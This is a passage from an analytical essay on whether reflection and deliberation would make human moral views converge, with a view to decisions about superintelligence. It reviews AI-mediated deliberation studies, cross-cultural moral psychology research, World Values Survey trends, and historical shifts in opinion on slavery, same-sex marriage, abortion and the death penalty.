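In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The study took place in Britain in 2023 and involved 5,734 people, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted statements the group might agree on, and a second predicted how much each member would endorse them. The members criticized the best draft, and the system revised it in response.

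Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a modest margin. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided afterwards, so some people had changed their minds and not just agreed on wording. The researchers then repeated the work with a representative sample of the British population. On some topics, separate groups moved in the same direction.

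This last result bears most directly on convergence, because groups that never met can't have been conforming to one another. But the same system mediated for all of them. If its drafts were biased, they would have influenced every group slightly in the same direction, and we could not distinguish this from a shared response to the arguments. Using several mediators trained in different ways would be a fairer test. The system also gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight after members criticized its drafts. That might help a group's cohesion, but it makes the final statement a less accurate guide to what the members thought.

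*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation, which does not aim at consensus. This matters when results from such systems are used as evidence of convergence, because a mediator rewarded for agreement will tend to find it whether or not the participants' deeper views have come together.

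Later work has mostly extended the method. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to spare them from having to read, write and return as a discussion develops. But the representatives may agree without the people they represent having changed their minds. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if an AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI-mediated discussion about superintelligence might therefore leave out some of the people most opposed to building it, and so make agreement seem more widespread than it is.

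Another 2024 experiment asked people directly which values are wiser than others. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI system should answer three divisive requests, including one from a person seeking advice about abortion. From each interview, the chatbot wrote a description of the participant's value, meaning what they thought the AI should pay attention to when giving advice. Other participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser, and the researchers used these judgments to link the values in a "moral graph". Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the method gave these people no extra weight.

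About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the result fair even when their own value did not win. This is an encouraging sign that people can recognize someone else's value as an improvement on their own, which would have to happen for reflection to bring values together. But participants were judging how to advise a stranger, and nearly everyone can accept that an adviser should listen and help the person think. They might have agreed much less about whether abortion is wrong. In 2025 the group set out a broader programme called full-stack alignment, which would apply such models of value to institutions as well as AI systems.

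### Citizens' deliberations about AI

Since 2023, organizers have used several of these methods on AI itself. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap in opinion between people who had used chatbots and those who had not generally narrowed in a forum that Stanford and Meta held on AI chatbots. This fits the pattern of America in One Room, since experience of a new product is information that participants can share in an afternoon.

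In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open even to these uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardized ones, and wanted the agent to ask about the user's norms instead of guessing them. Neither account gives participants' opinions before and after the discussion, so they show what people agreed on but not whether the discussion brought them together.

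The agreement on asking the user doesn't require anyone to give up their own norms. An Indian and an American who disagree about manners or family duties can both support an agent that follows whichever norms its user prefers. A decision about whether to build superintelligence can't be adjusted for each person in this way, because everyone has to live with the same decision.

*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a forum that comes closer to a test of convergence. Samples from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa deliberated separately. Overall, participants were positive about AI agents but wanted control over them, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what they were doing. Comparing the differences between the five countries' views before and after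 deliberation would show whether separate publics given the same briefing move towards one another.

Other deliberations have dealt with rules for existing systems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring and housing. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. A month later, a citizens' assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes these proposals and a survey of 734 residents.

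Questions about chatbots, agents and hiring software concern how to control technology that is assumed to be coming, whereas the question about superintelligence is whether to build it at all. People have begun to propose assemblies on that question. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for an assembly on the pace of advanced AI that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give citizens' deliberation a place in international AI governance, was still designing community assemblies in September 2026. For now, evidence of the wider public's views on superintelligence comes mainly from opinion polls, which record what people think before such deliberation.

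### How far a weekend can stand in for reflection

The sessions in Dallas lasted 90 minutes each. If each of the five subjects had one session in small groups and one with the experts, participants spent about three hours on each subject, or a little under 20 minutes on each of the 47 proposals. They had better information than usual and heard the other side, as they would in idealized reflection, but they had far less time. They also rated policies rather than the values behind them, so we can't tell whether a Republican who came to accept more refugees had changed his mind about what he owes to foreigners or about what refugees do when they arrive.

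This matters less for the modest claim that people would reach the same verdict on one decision, which doesn't require their values to change. The weekend of deliberation is direct but weak evidence for that claim. Republicans and Democrats moved towards the same answers on many questions where agreement had seemed hopeless, often in a direction that compromise alone can't explain. The evidence is weaker for questions on which people's own interests differ. After a weekend of listening politely to each other, an eighty-year-old would still have less time to wait for superintelligence than a twenty-year-old.

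Short experiments can tell us more if they recruit people who start far apart. In the model of reflection as a random walk, two people who start together are almost equally close after four steps whether or not they are pulled towards a shared point. If they start 20 units apart, the gap after four steps is still about 20 with no pull, but falls to about 13 if each moves 10% of the way towards the shared point at every step. A real pull should therefore show early among opponents. An early narrowing wouldn't show that they would eventually agree, though, because two people drawn towards different points a few units apart would also close most of a 20-unit gap.

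We also need to know whether people have moved towards one view or only towards their own group. Suppose 1,000 people rate a superintelligence project from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and we put them in random groups of ten. Before any discussion, two people typically differ by the square root of 2 × 9, or 4.2 points. Two group averages typically differ by only the square root of 2 × 0.9, or 1.3 points, because the variance of an average of ten people is a tenth of the variance of one person.

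If every group now talks until its members agree completely, each might settle on the average it started with. The groups might instead move further in the direction they already leaned, as Sunstein's groups did, and end up twice as far from the overall average. Or good arguments might draw every group halfway towards a common answer.

| Typical difference, in points | Two people from different groups | The averages of two groups |
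|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Each group settles on its own average | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Each group doubles its initial lean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Arguments draw each group halfway to a common answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In all three cases, people from different groups end up closer together, even when the groups have polarized. A survey that measured only whether participants agreed more afterwards would therefore count each case as a success. Comparing the groups' averages distinguishes the cases. The averages stay 1.3 points apart if people only compromise, and move closer only if something draws separate groups in the same direction. With about 40 small groups, America in One Room was large enough for this comparison, although its groups shared briefing papers and expert sessions and so were not fully separate.

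A test of convergence on superintelligence could use the same measure. Organizers would recruit supporters and opponents of building it, mix them in many separate groups, and have different teams prepare the briefings, so that groups did not agree merely because they had read the same document. Each person would estimate the chance of catastrophe and state the highest chance they would accept. Leo and Mira still disagreed about whether to build after their risk estimates moved closer, and asking only whether they supported building it would not have shown why. Some participants would work through the same material alone, to help separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in a group.

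Half the groups would first discuss the risk of extinction, and the other half would first discuss the diseases a superintelligence might cure. Organizers would then compare how much risk each half would accept, and ask everyone again a year later. If the two averages matched, and still matched after a year, that would be better evidence of convergence than any study has yet produced. If the groups that began with extinction still accepted less risk than the groups that began with disease, the verdict of a single assembly, such as the one Landemore proposes, would depend partly on who wrote its agenda.

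## Checking for differences that no facts would remove

Most of the experiments on reflection took place in the United States and Britain, so their participants had much of their upbringing in common. A decision about superintelligence would affect every culture, and fundamental disagreements between cultures would count against convergence.

### Explaining a difference away

Philosophers look for fundamental disagreement by ruling out other explanations. They take a practice that one culture accepts and another condemns, and ask whether the two cultures hold different factual beliefs about it or apply the same principle to different conditions. They also check for bad reasoning and self-interest. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call these "defusing explanations". If none of them accounts for the difference, it may be fundamental.

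Living conditions can explain some striking differences. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, gives the example of infanticide. Two societies could both hold that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, but one might suffer famines in which parents can't feed every child.

In other cases the explanation is a belief. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) examines how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They seem to ignore whether the couple knew that they were related, because they believe that incest brings catastrophe, such as failed crops and miscarriages, either way, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But the same adults judge other wrongs much as a European would, as *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) recounts. Someone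 who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident apologizes and replaces it, while someone who does it on purpose faces a village assembly and has to pay extra. A visitor who studied only incest would have mistaken a difference in belief for a fundamental moral disagreement.

Checking for bad reasoning takes more care, because we can easily mistake another culture's way of reasoning for an error. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages, with abstract principles above convention. People in collectivist cultures appeal to convention more often, and Kohlberg thought their way of life held back their moral development. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021), a review of this research, rejects this explanation as a Western bias and argues that other cultures have equally sophisticated moralities built on different principles. If we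 counted every appeal to convention as a mistake, any agreement we got that way would come from our definition of a mistake.

Richard Brandt, who later proposed cognitive psychotherapy as a test of desires, looked for a difference that would pass these checks. Published accounts of other cultures rarely recorded enough about people's factual beliefs, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published it in 1954 as *Hopi Ethics*. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt tried to find out whether the Hopi thought that birds feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for suffering. They believed neither, and he concluded that Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" to animal suffering.

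Michele Moody-Adams, a moral philosopher, objected in 1997 that acts and words take their meaning from their culture, so we can't be sure that people from two cultures are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviews can tell us a good deal about such differences. It adds that if they couldn't, nobody could use evidence from other cultures to argue for agreement either.

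Brandt's later work raises another doubt. Cognitive psychotherapy would require people to dwell on what they know, and the Hopi could have known that a bird feels pain without doing so. Many Americans who would object to the children's game eat meat from factory farms, and a single class on the subject changed some students' opinions. The two groups may have differed mainly in which animals they had learned to think about. Brandt's study makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for their disagreement, but it can't show what either group would have thought after reflection.

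### Honour and insult

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared white Americans from the South and the North. In a culture of honour, a man who lets an insult pass looks weak, so he must answer it, with violence if necessary. Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern version to settlers from remote parts of Britain who had lived by herding. Herds are easier to steal than land, and where the law is weak, a reputation for toughness protects the owner. Other researchers have disputed the link between herding and killing, but this doesn't affect the argument about convergence, which depends on what southerners think now.

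In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. The researchers also wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a hard-working man of 27 with one conviction. In some letters he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and dared him to step outside. In others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but replies to the thief did not differ by region. One southern employer wrote that anyone could have ended up in the killer's situation, and invited him to drop in.

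The laboratory experiment used white male students at the University of Michigan. They gave a saliva sample, supposedly to measure their blood sugar, and then walked down a narrow corridor, where a man working for the researchers bumped into some of them and swore at them. A second sample showed how their hormones had changed. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up by about 80% in insulted southerners, by about a third in insulted northerners, and by about 40% in students who weren't insulted. Testosterone, which is associated with aggression, rose by more than 10% in insulted southerners and by about 5% in everyone else.

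In 2008 Doris and Plakias used these findings to argue against the claim that ideal reflection would make moral views converge. They argued that self-interest doesn't explain the difference, since southerners gain nothing obvious from being quick to fight, and the employers sympathized with a stranger. Disagreement about the facts doesn't explain it either, because both groups recognize an insult. And there is no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same case and adds that if two groups with a common language and so many common beliefs would not converge, peoples with less in common are even less likely to.

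But hormones show how upset someone is, not whether he thinks violence is right. The philosophers Brian Leiter and Ben Fraser and the psychologist Marc Hauser also question whether the two regions really disagree. Both may think the killing wrong, and southerners may condemn it less strongly or forgive it more easily. Doris and Plakias also pass over the factual question of what happens to a man who ignores an insult. The insulted southerners were more likely than the northerners to think the insult had damaged their reputation. If they were right about how people at home would treat them, the two groups may partly have been applying similar values to different conditions.

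Fitzpatrick's reply applies to almost every study of this type. He borrows Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich's theory that children absorb the norms of the people around them without noticing, and that these norms later produce quick, emotional judgments. Most people rarely examine these judgments. In reflective equilibrium, a person starts with them and then keeps or revises them. Disagreement between people who have never tried this method is therefore weak evidence about whether the method would end it, and Fitzpatrick doesn't claim that it would. He adds that unreflective agreement across cultures is also weak evidence, because it may come only from a common inheritance.

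### Shared themes and shared rankings

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, including Stich and Fitzpatrick, ran a larger comparison, *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016). They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In the stories, a man hit someone, stole a bag, poisoned a village well or ate a forbidden food, either deliberately or by accident.

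Across the societies, a man who acted deliberately or had a motive faced about five times the odds of a harsher judgment. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba of Namibia and on the Fijian island of Yasawa, intent and motive made no significant difference overall. People in every society excused a man who struck someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket of water and put out a fire. But no society excused a man because he sincerely believed it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up. If that attitude survived reflection, people who opposed building superintelligence would blame its builders even if the builders sincerely believed they were right.

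Some of the variation can be explained without a basic difference in values. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a common well, and so would blame a man who did it by mistake. American law similarly holds the owner of a wild animal responsible for the injuries it causes, however careful he was. A reanalysis of the 2016 data found that societies with tighter kinship excused mistakes less. Barrett and Saxe conclude that every society considers people's reasons in some situations and ignores them in others. The study had about 32 people from each society, too few to show how much disagreement would remain once everyone agreed on what counts as reasonable care.

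Other researchers have looked for rules that all societies accept. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They searched more than 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping one's family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 moral judgments they found of these behaviours, 961 were favourable. In the one exception, people in Chuuk, in Micronesia, admired a man who openly took others' property, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of them. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to search records of another 196 societies and again found most of the rules in most places.

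In Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry says that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code," but his data support a narrower claim. The records show that people approve of bravery and of respect for property, but not which matters more when the two conflict, as they did in Chuuk. Two societies could accept all seven rules and still rank them differently, since there are 5,040 possible rankings. The records also describe only what people approved of, so we can't learn from them which rules would survive reflection.

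A thought experiment shows how people can accept the same values and still disagree. A murder has taken place in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The townspeople will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities don't know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. Fitzpatrick describes an unpublished study in which American students tended to call this wrong, while Chinese students tended to call it right. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer. The Chinese students also tended to hold the townspeople responsible for his punishment, which suggests that they too thought it bad to punish the innocent.

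Suppose Nora and Paul both think it wrong to frame an innocent man and wrong to let people die in a riot that framing him would prevent. Nora would frame him only if that saved at least 50 lives, and Paul would if it saved at least five. They would agree on what to do if the riot would kill three people or 200. If it would kill 20, Paul would frame him and Nora wouldn't, although they accept the same two values and agree on all the facts. A survey that asked them only what they value would record complete agreement.

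People do share some rankings. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' paper lists an earlier study of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general agreement on the relative seriousness of a set of offences. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three trolley cases. In every country, more people accepted diverting the trolley at a switch than pushing a man off a footbridge. Acceptance was in between for diverting the trolley onto a loop where a man's body stops it. But the share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. It was lower where people find it harder to replace their friends and partners, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice anyone makes a person seem more trustworthy. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming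 community in Nicaragua, which fits poorly with that explanation if its members also have few chances to choose new partners.

The trolley cases came from the Moral Machine, a website that also asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. In 2018 Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, so they don't represent their countries. Still, a difference over how much age matters would affect a decision about superintelligence, because an early launch offers the most to old people and puts more years of life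 at risk for young people.

A way of judging that cultures share can also make them disagree. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) found that people tend to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. If people in every country judge this way, they will care most about harm close to home, so people in different countries will worry about different harms. An ideal observer would not have this bias, but someone who had only learned more facts might keep it.

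### National values since 1981

If wealth, education and contact with other countries were enough to make values converge, values should have converged somewhat over the last forty years. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using the World Values Survey, which has put the same questions to people in many countries since 1981. They analyzed answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they calculated each country's average answer and measured how widely the averages were spread in each of seven rounds of the survey.

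The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience, by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Most of the growth came in the earlier rounds. Over the same period, the values of neighbouring countries became more alike.

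The survey can't show that reflection drives cultures apart, because it doesn't record who reflected. A growing gap also doesn't show that two countries will end up with different values. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 20% to 80% over forty years in one country, and another follows the same path twenty years later. The gap grows to 30 points in the first twenty years, stays there for the next twenty, and closes over the last twenty. A survey that ended after forty years would show the gap opening but not closing. Some of the data fit this pattern. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but faster in Canada, so the gap grew by half. Pakistan's answers on obedience fit less well, because they moved in the opposite direction from Australia's.

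Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Norway and Sweden have formed a consensus around personal freedom, and China and Ghana around other values. Similarly, members of the discussion groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs came to agree with one another as the two cities' views moved apart. Agreement within a country may therefore come from people adjusting to their neighbours, so it is poor evidence that the rest of the world would agree with them.

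In a 2025 study, Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and colleagues found a similar mixture. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate various everyday behaviours were in different situations. They explained much of the variation by the priority each society gives to care and liberty over purity, again a difference in ranking. Compared with answers collected about twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

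Attitudes to AI also differ between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. We can't infer from this that Americans and South Koreans have different values. They may instead expect AI to do different things, or differ in how much they trust those who would control it. A fair test would have to rule out both explanations.

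### Whether reflection would outgrow a culture

Fitzpatrick points out that people in these studies haven't reflected, but that doesn't show where they would end up if they did. Stich argued in 2009 that they would stay divided. In his view, reflective equilibrium removes inconsistencies and tidies up the norms a person has inherited, but the result depends mostly on the starting point.

Fitzpatrick offers three replies on behalf of the moral realist. First, coherence requires a person's beliefs to support and explain one another as well as be consistent. Few inherited moralities could meet that standard without extensive revision, which might remove many of the original differences. Second, factual beliefs may limit which moralities a person can coherently hold. The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested that the dispute between utilitarians and followers of Rawls depends partly on what a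 person is, a question they might find easier to settle. The third reply comes from Michael DePaul, who thought people should seek out experiences that might change their minds, such as novels and conversations with those who live differently.

None of these replies shows that people's revisions would converge. Two cultures could each revise their morality thoroughly and still end up with different coherent systems. Fitzpatrick himself thinks we can't yet say whether optimism or pessimism is more reasonable, partly because nobody has fully specified the method. For example, the method doesn't settle whether someone may give up a factual belief to save a moral one, or how to choose among several ways of restoring coherence. He also doubts that people notice their own inconsistencies well enough to carry out the method.

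Surveys can still identify moral differences that reflection would have to resolve. In 2010, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, judged causing a harm to be no worse than failing to prevent it, while Mayan people in a nearby town and Western internet users judged causing it to be substantially worse. Someone who keeps that distinction after reflection will think it worse to launch a superintelligence that kills a million people than to delay one while a million people die of diseases it would have cured, while someone who rejects the distinction will think the two equally bad. Learning more facts about AI and disease would not show either person whether to keep the distinction.

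## Reading the history of moral controversies

Surveys of national values go back only to 1981, but some moral disputes have lasted for centuries, and we know how they ended in many cases. If societies that began far apart keep reaching the same view by reasoning, that would be good evidence that reflection makes people agree. It would be much weaker evidence if war, money or the wish to fit in led them there.

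### The argument from moral progress

Peter Singer gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it's good for me" convinces nobody else. They need reasons that others could accept, which commits them to counting other people's interests as well as their own. Someone who accepts this within their own tribe will find it hard to explain why it should stop at the tribe's edge. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because a person who steps on may travel further than they meant to. He thought reasoning had already led many people from concern for their families to concern for all humanity, and that it should lead them on to concern for animals.

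Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses the historical record to defend moral realism. He argues that societies around the world have been moving for centuries, on many issues at once, towards what he calls liberalism, a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of each individual and opposes needless coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Most governments gave up torture, and women won the vote in one country after another. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now.

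Huemer then considers other explanations. Genes change too slowly to explain shifts such as the abolition of segregation laws in the United States in the 1960s. Culture can change fast enough, but that doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Historians can explain each change separately. Abraham Lincoln, for example, freed slaves partly to help win a war. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if dozens of unrelated causes had all favoured the same moral outlook.

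Huemer concludes that people gradually recognized that liberal values are correct, much as astronomers in different countries came to agree about how the Earth formed. He adds that belief in human equality runs against the biases we would expect from evolution and culture, such as favouring one's own group, so it looks like a product of reflection. This responds to Street's view that people can only test their values against other values that evolution has also distorted.

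*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) accepts that there seems to have been a global shift towards liberal values, but argues that moral anti-realism explains it better than moral realism does. Supporters of convergence don't need to settle that dispute, because even if there are no moral facts, people could reach agreement by reasoning from attitudes that all humans share. But they need reasoning to have caused the shift, and we can only check that case by case.

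### Slavery and polygamy

Slavery is the best case for the argument that values converge. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and in the Book of Exodus a master goes unpunished if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. Today slavery is illegal in every country. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, but Saudi Arabia did not do so until 1962 and Mauritania until 1981.

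Within Britain, argument was a major cause of the slave trade's abolition. Campaigners published the testimony of formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up the trade because its sugar colonies were in decline, but Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for sixty years, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

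Elsewhere, force did more to end slavery and the slave trade. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rebelled in 1791 and defeated the armies that tried to subdue them. In the United States, ending slavery took a civil war. Britain pressed other states to give up the slave trade, and in 1845 Parliament authorized the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships. British warships entered Brazilian ports in 1850, and that year Brazil, which had ignored its earlier ban on the trade, passed a new one and enforced it. Slavery remained legal in Brazil for another 38 years.

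Argument changed opinion in Britain, which happened to have the world's strongest navy, and the navy helped to spread abolition. If campaigners had won first in a weak country, other states might have resisted abolition much longer. But the change of belief has outlasted the naval pressure. Britain no longer stops slave ships, yet no recognized government argues for bringing slavery back. Slaveholders also profited from slavery and defended it with false claims about the people they enslaved. Ideal reflection would remove the false claims, so the dispute over slavery may never have been a fundamental disagreement.

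Coercion explains much more of the end of Mormon polygamy, which Forethought gives as an example of agreement under pressure. The church announced the practice publicly in 1852. Congress banned it in American territories in 1862, and in 1887 dissolved the church as a legal corporation and let the government seize its property. The Supreme Court upheld the 1887 law in May 1890, and the church gave way four months later. Some members carried on in secret until the church began to expel them in 1904, and a few breakaway groups still practise polygamy.

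Most Mormons today share the general American view that polygamy is wrong. In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), 77% of Americans called it morally wrong and 19% morally acceptable. There is no reason to doubt that Mormons who now disapprove of it are sincere, but their sincerity doesn't show that the church reached this view by reflecting.

### American opinion on marriage, abortion and the death penalty

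Same-sex marriage seems a better example of persuasion. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who favoured legalizing it rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. Nobody forced them to change their minds, and most Americans already supported it when the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015. Over those years many people learned that a friend or relative was gay, and saw how little harm the marriages did.

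Support for same-sex marriage has since slipped to 65%, mostly because Republican support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Democratic support stayed at 87%. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. Republicans are unlikely to have learned anything about same-sex marriage in those four years that Democrats didn't, so many of those who changed their minds were probably following their party. Some of the earlier rise in support may have had a similar cause.

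Opinion on abortion has moved much less. When Gallup first asked about it in 1975, 21% of Americans thought abortion should be legal under any circumstances, 54% only under certain circumstances, and 22% never. By May 2026 the figures were 33%, 48% and 17%. In between, support for legal abortion under any circumstances grew to about a third in the early 1990s, fell back to 21% in 2009 and reached 35% in 2022.

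The sharpest recent shift in American opinion on abortion came in May 2022, shortly after the press published a leaked draft of the ruling that ended the constitutional right to it. The share of Americans who wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances was 53%, up from 45% in 2021. People had been hearing the main arguments for fifty years, so the prospect of losing the right probably moved them more than any new argument. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026) reports that the country has since settled into a near-even split, with 48% for broad legality and 49% against. Support is 75% among Democrats and 15% among Republicans.

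U.S. support for the death penalty has both fallen and risen since Gallup first asked about it in 1936. It was 58% that year, according to AllSides' *U.S. Support for Death Penalty Holds Above Majority Level* (2020). It fell to 42% in 1966 and rose to 80% in 1994, when Americans were especially worried about crime. In October 2026 it was 49%, which Angelus News' *Poll* describes as the first result below a majority since 1971.

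Measured support for the death penalty also depends on whether pollsters ask online or by telephone. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, found 66% support in an online survey in July. When their organization, the Pew Research Center, ran telephone and online surveys at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. If some people are reluctant to admit their support to an interviewer, part of what looks like moral change in telephone polls may be a change in what people are willing to say.

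The July survey gives better evidence than the 1991 Gallup poll about whether support for the death penalty depends on believing that executions deter murder. In Pew Research Center's *Views of administration of capital punishment* (2026), only 50% of supporters think the death penalty deters serious crime, while 90% think it morally justified for a crime like murder. Many supporters therefore reject the main factual argument for the death penalty but still support it. Support also falls with education, mainly among Democrats. It drops from 60% of Democrats with no more than a high school education to 36% of those with a postgraduate degree, but only from 87% to 81% among Republicans. If education led everyone towards the same view, we would expect a larger effect on Republicans.

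We can use the Gallup polls to check whether Americans came to agree with one another. The last column of the table gives the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. We calculated it as we did for the students in the ethics classes, counting everyone who wasn't in favour as opposed.

| Question | Year | In favour | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage | 1996 | 27% | 39% |
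| | 2022 | 71% | 41% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 46% |
| Abortion legal in all or most circumstances | 1994 | 46% | 50% |
| | 2009 | 34% | 45% |
| | 2026 | 48% | 50% |
| Death penalty for murder | 1966 | 42% | 49% |
| | 1994 | 80% | 32% |
| | 2026 | 49% | 50% |

We can easily mistake movement toward a view we like for convergence. Americans disagreed about same-sex marriage slightly more when support peaked than in 1996, because opinion had moved from one side to the other. They agreed most about the death penalty in 1994, when most supported it. Since then, opinion has moved in the liberal direction Huemer describes, and Americans have become more divided.

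An evenly divided public may still be moving toward a new consensus. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between Black and white Americans rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, so opinion was evenly split at some point in between. Support for same-sex marriage could follow the same path, though its decline among Republicans makes this less certain than it seemed in 2022. There is no such trend on abortion, where support for broad legality was almost the same in 2026 as in 1994.

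### Animals and the doubts about progress

Huemer finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values, but his examples all concern the treatment of humans. Singer's escalator should also have improved the lives of animals, and people worry about animals more than they used to. In 2026, 48% of Americans told Gallup that medical testing on animals was morally wrong. But factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought estimates that factory farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. The people who would have to change benefit from the cheap meat, and the animals can't object.

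MacAskill and Moorhouse use cases like this to argue that past moral progress is only weak evidence that humanity will converge on the right values. They first point out that our values come from the history we are assessing, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. Someone with other values would see a more mixed record. A classical utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy people could regret that families became smaller, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. They could also object to the huge rise in imprisonment.

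This is a good objection to the claim that we have been finding the truth, but a weaker one to the claim that societies have been coming to agree. We don't need to decide whether abolishing slavery was an improvement to see that every country has outlawed it.

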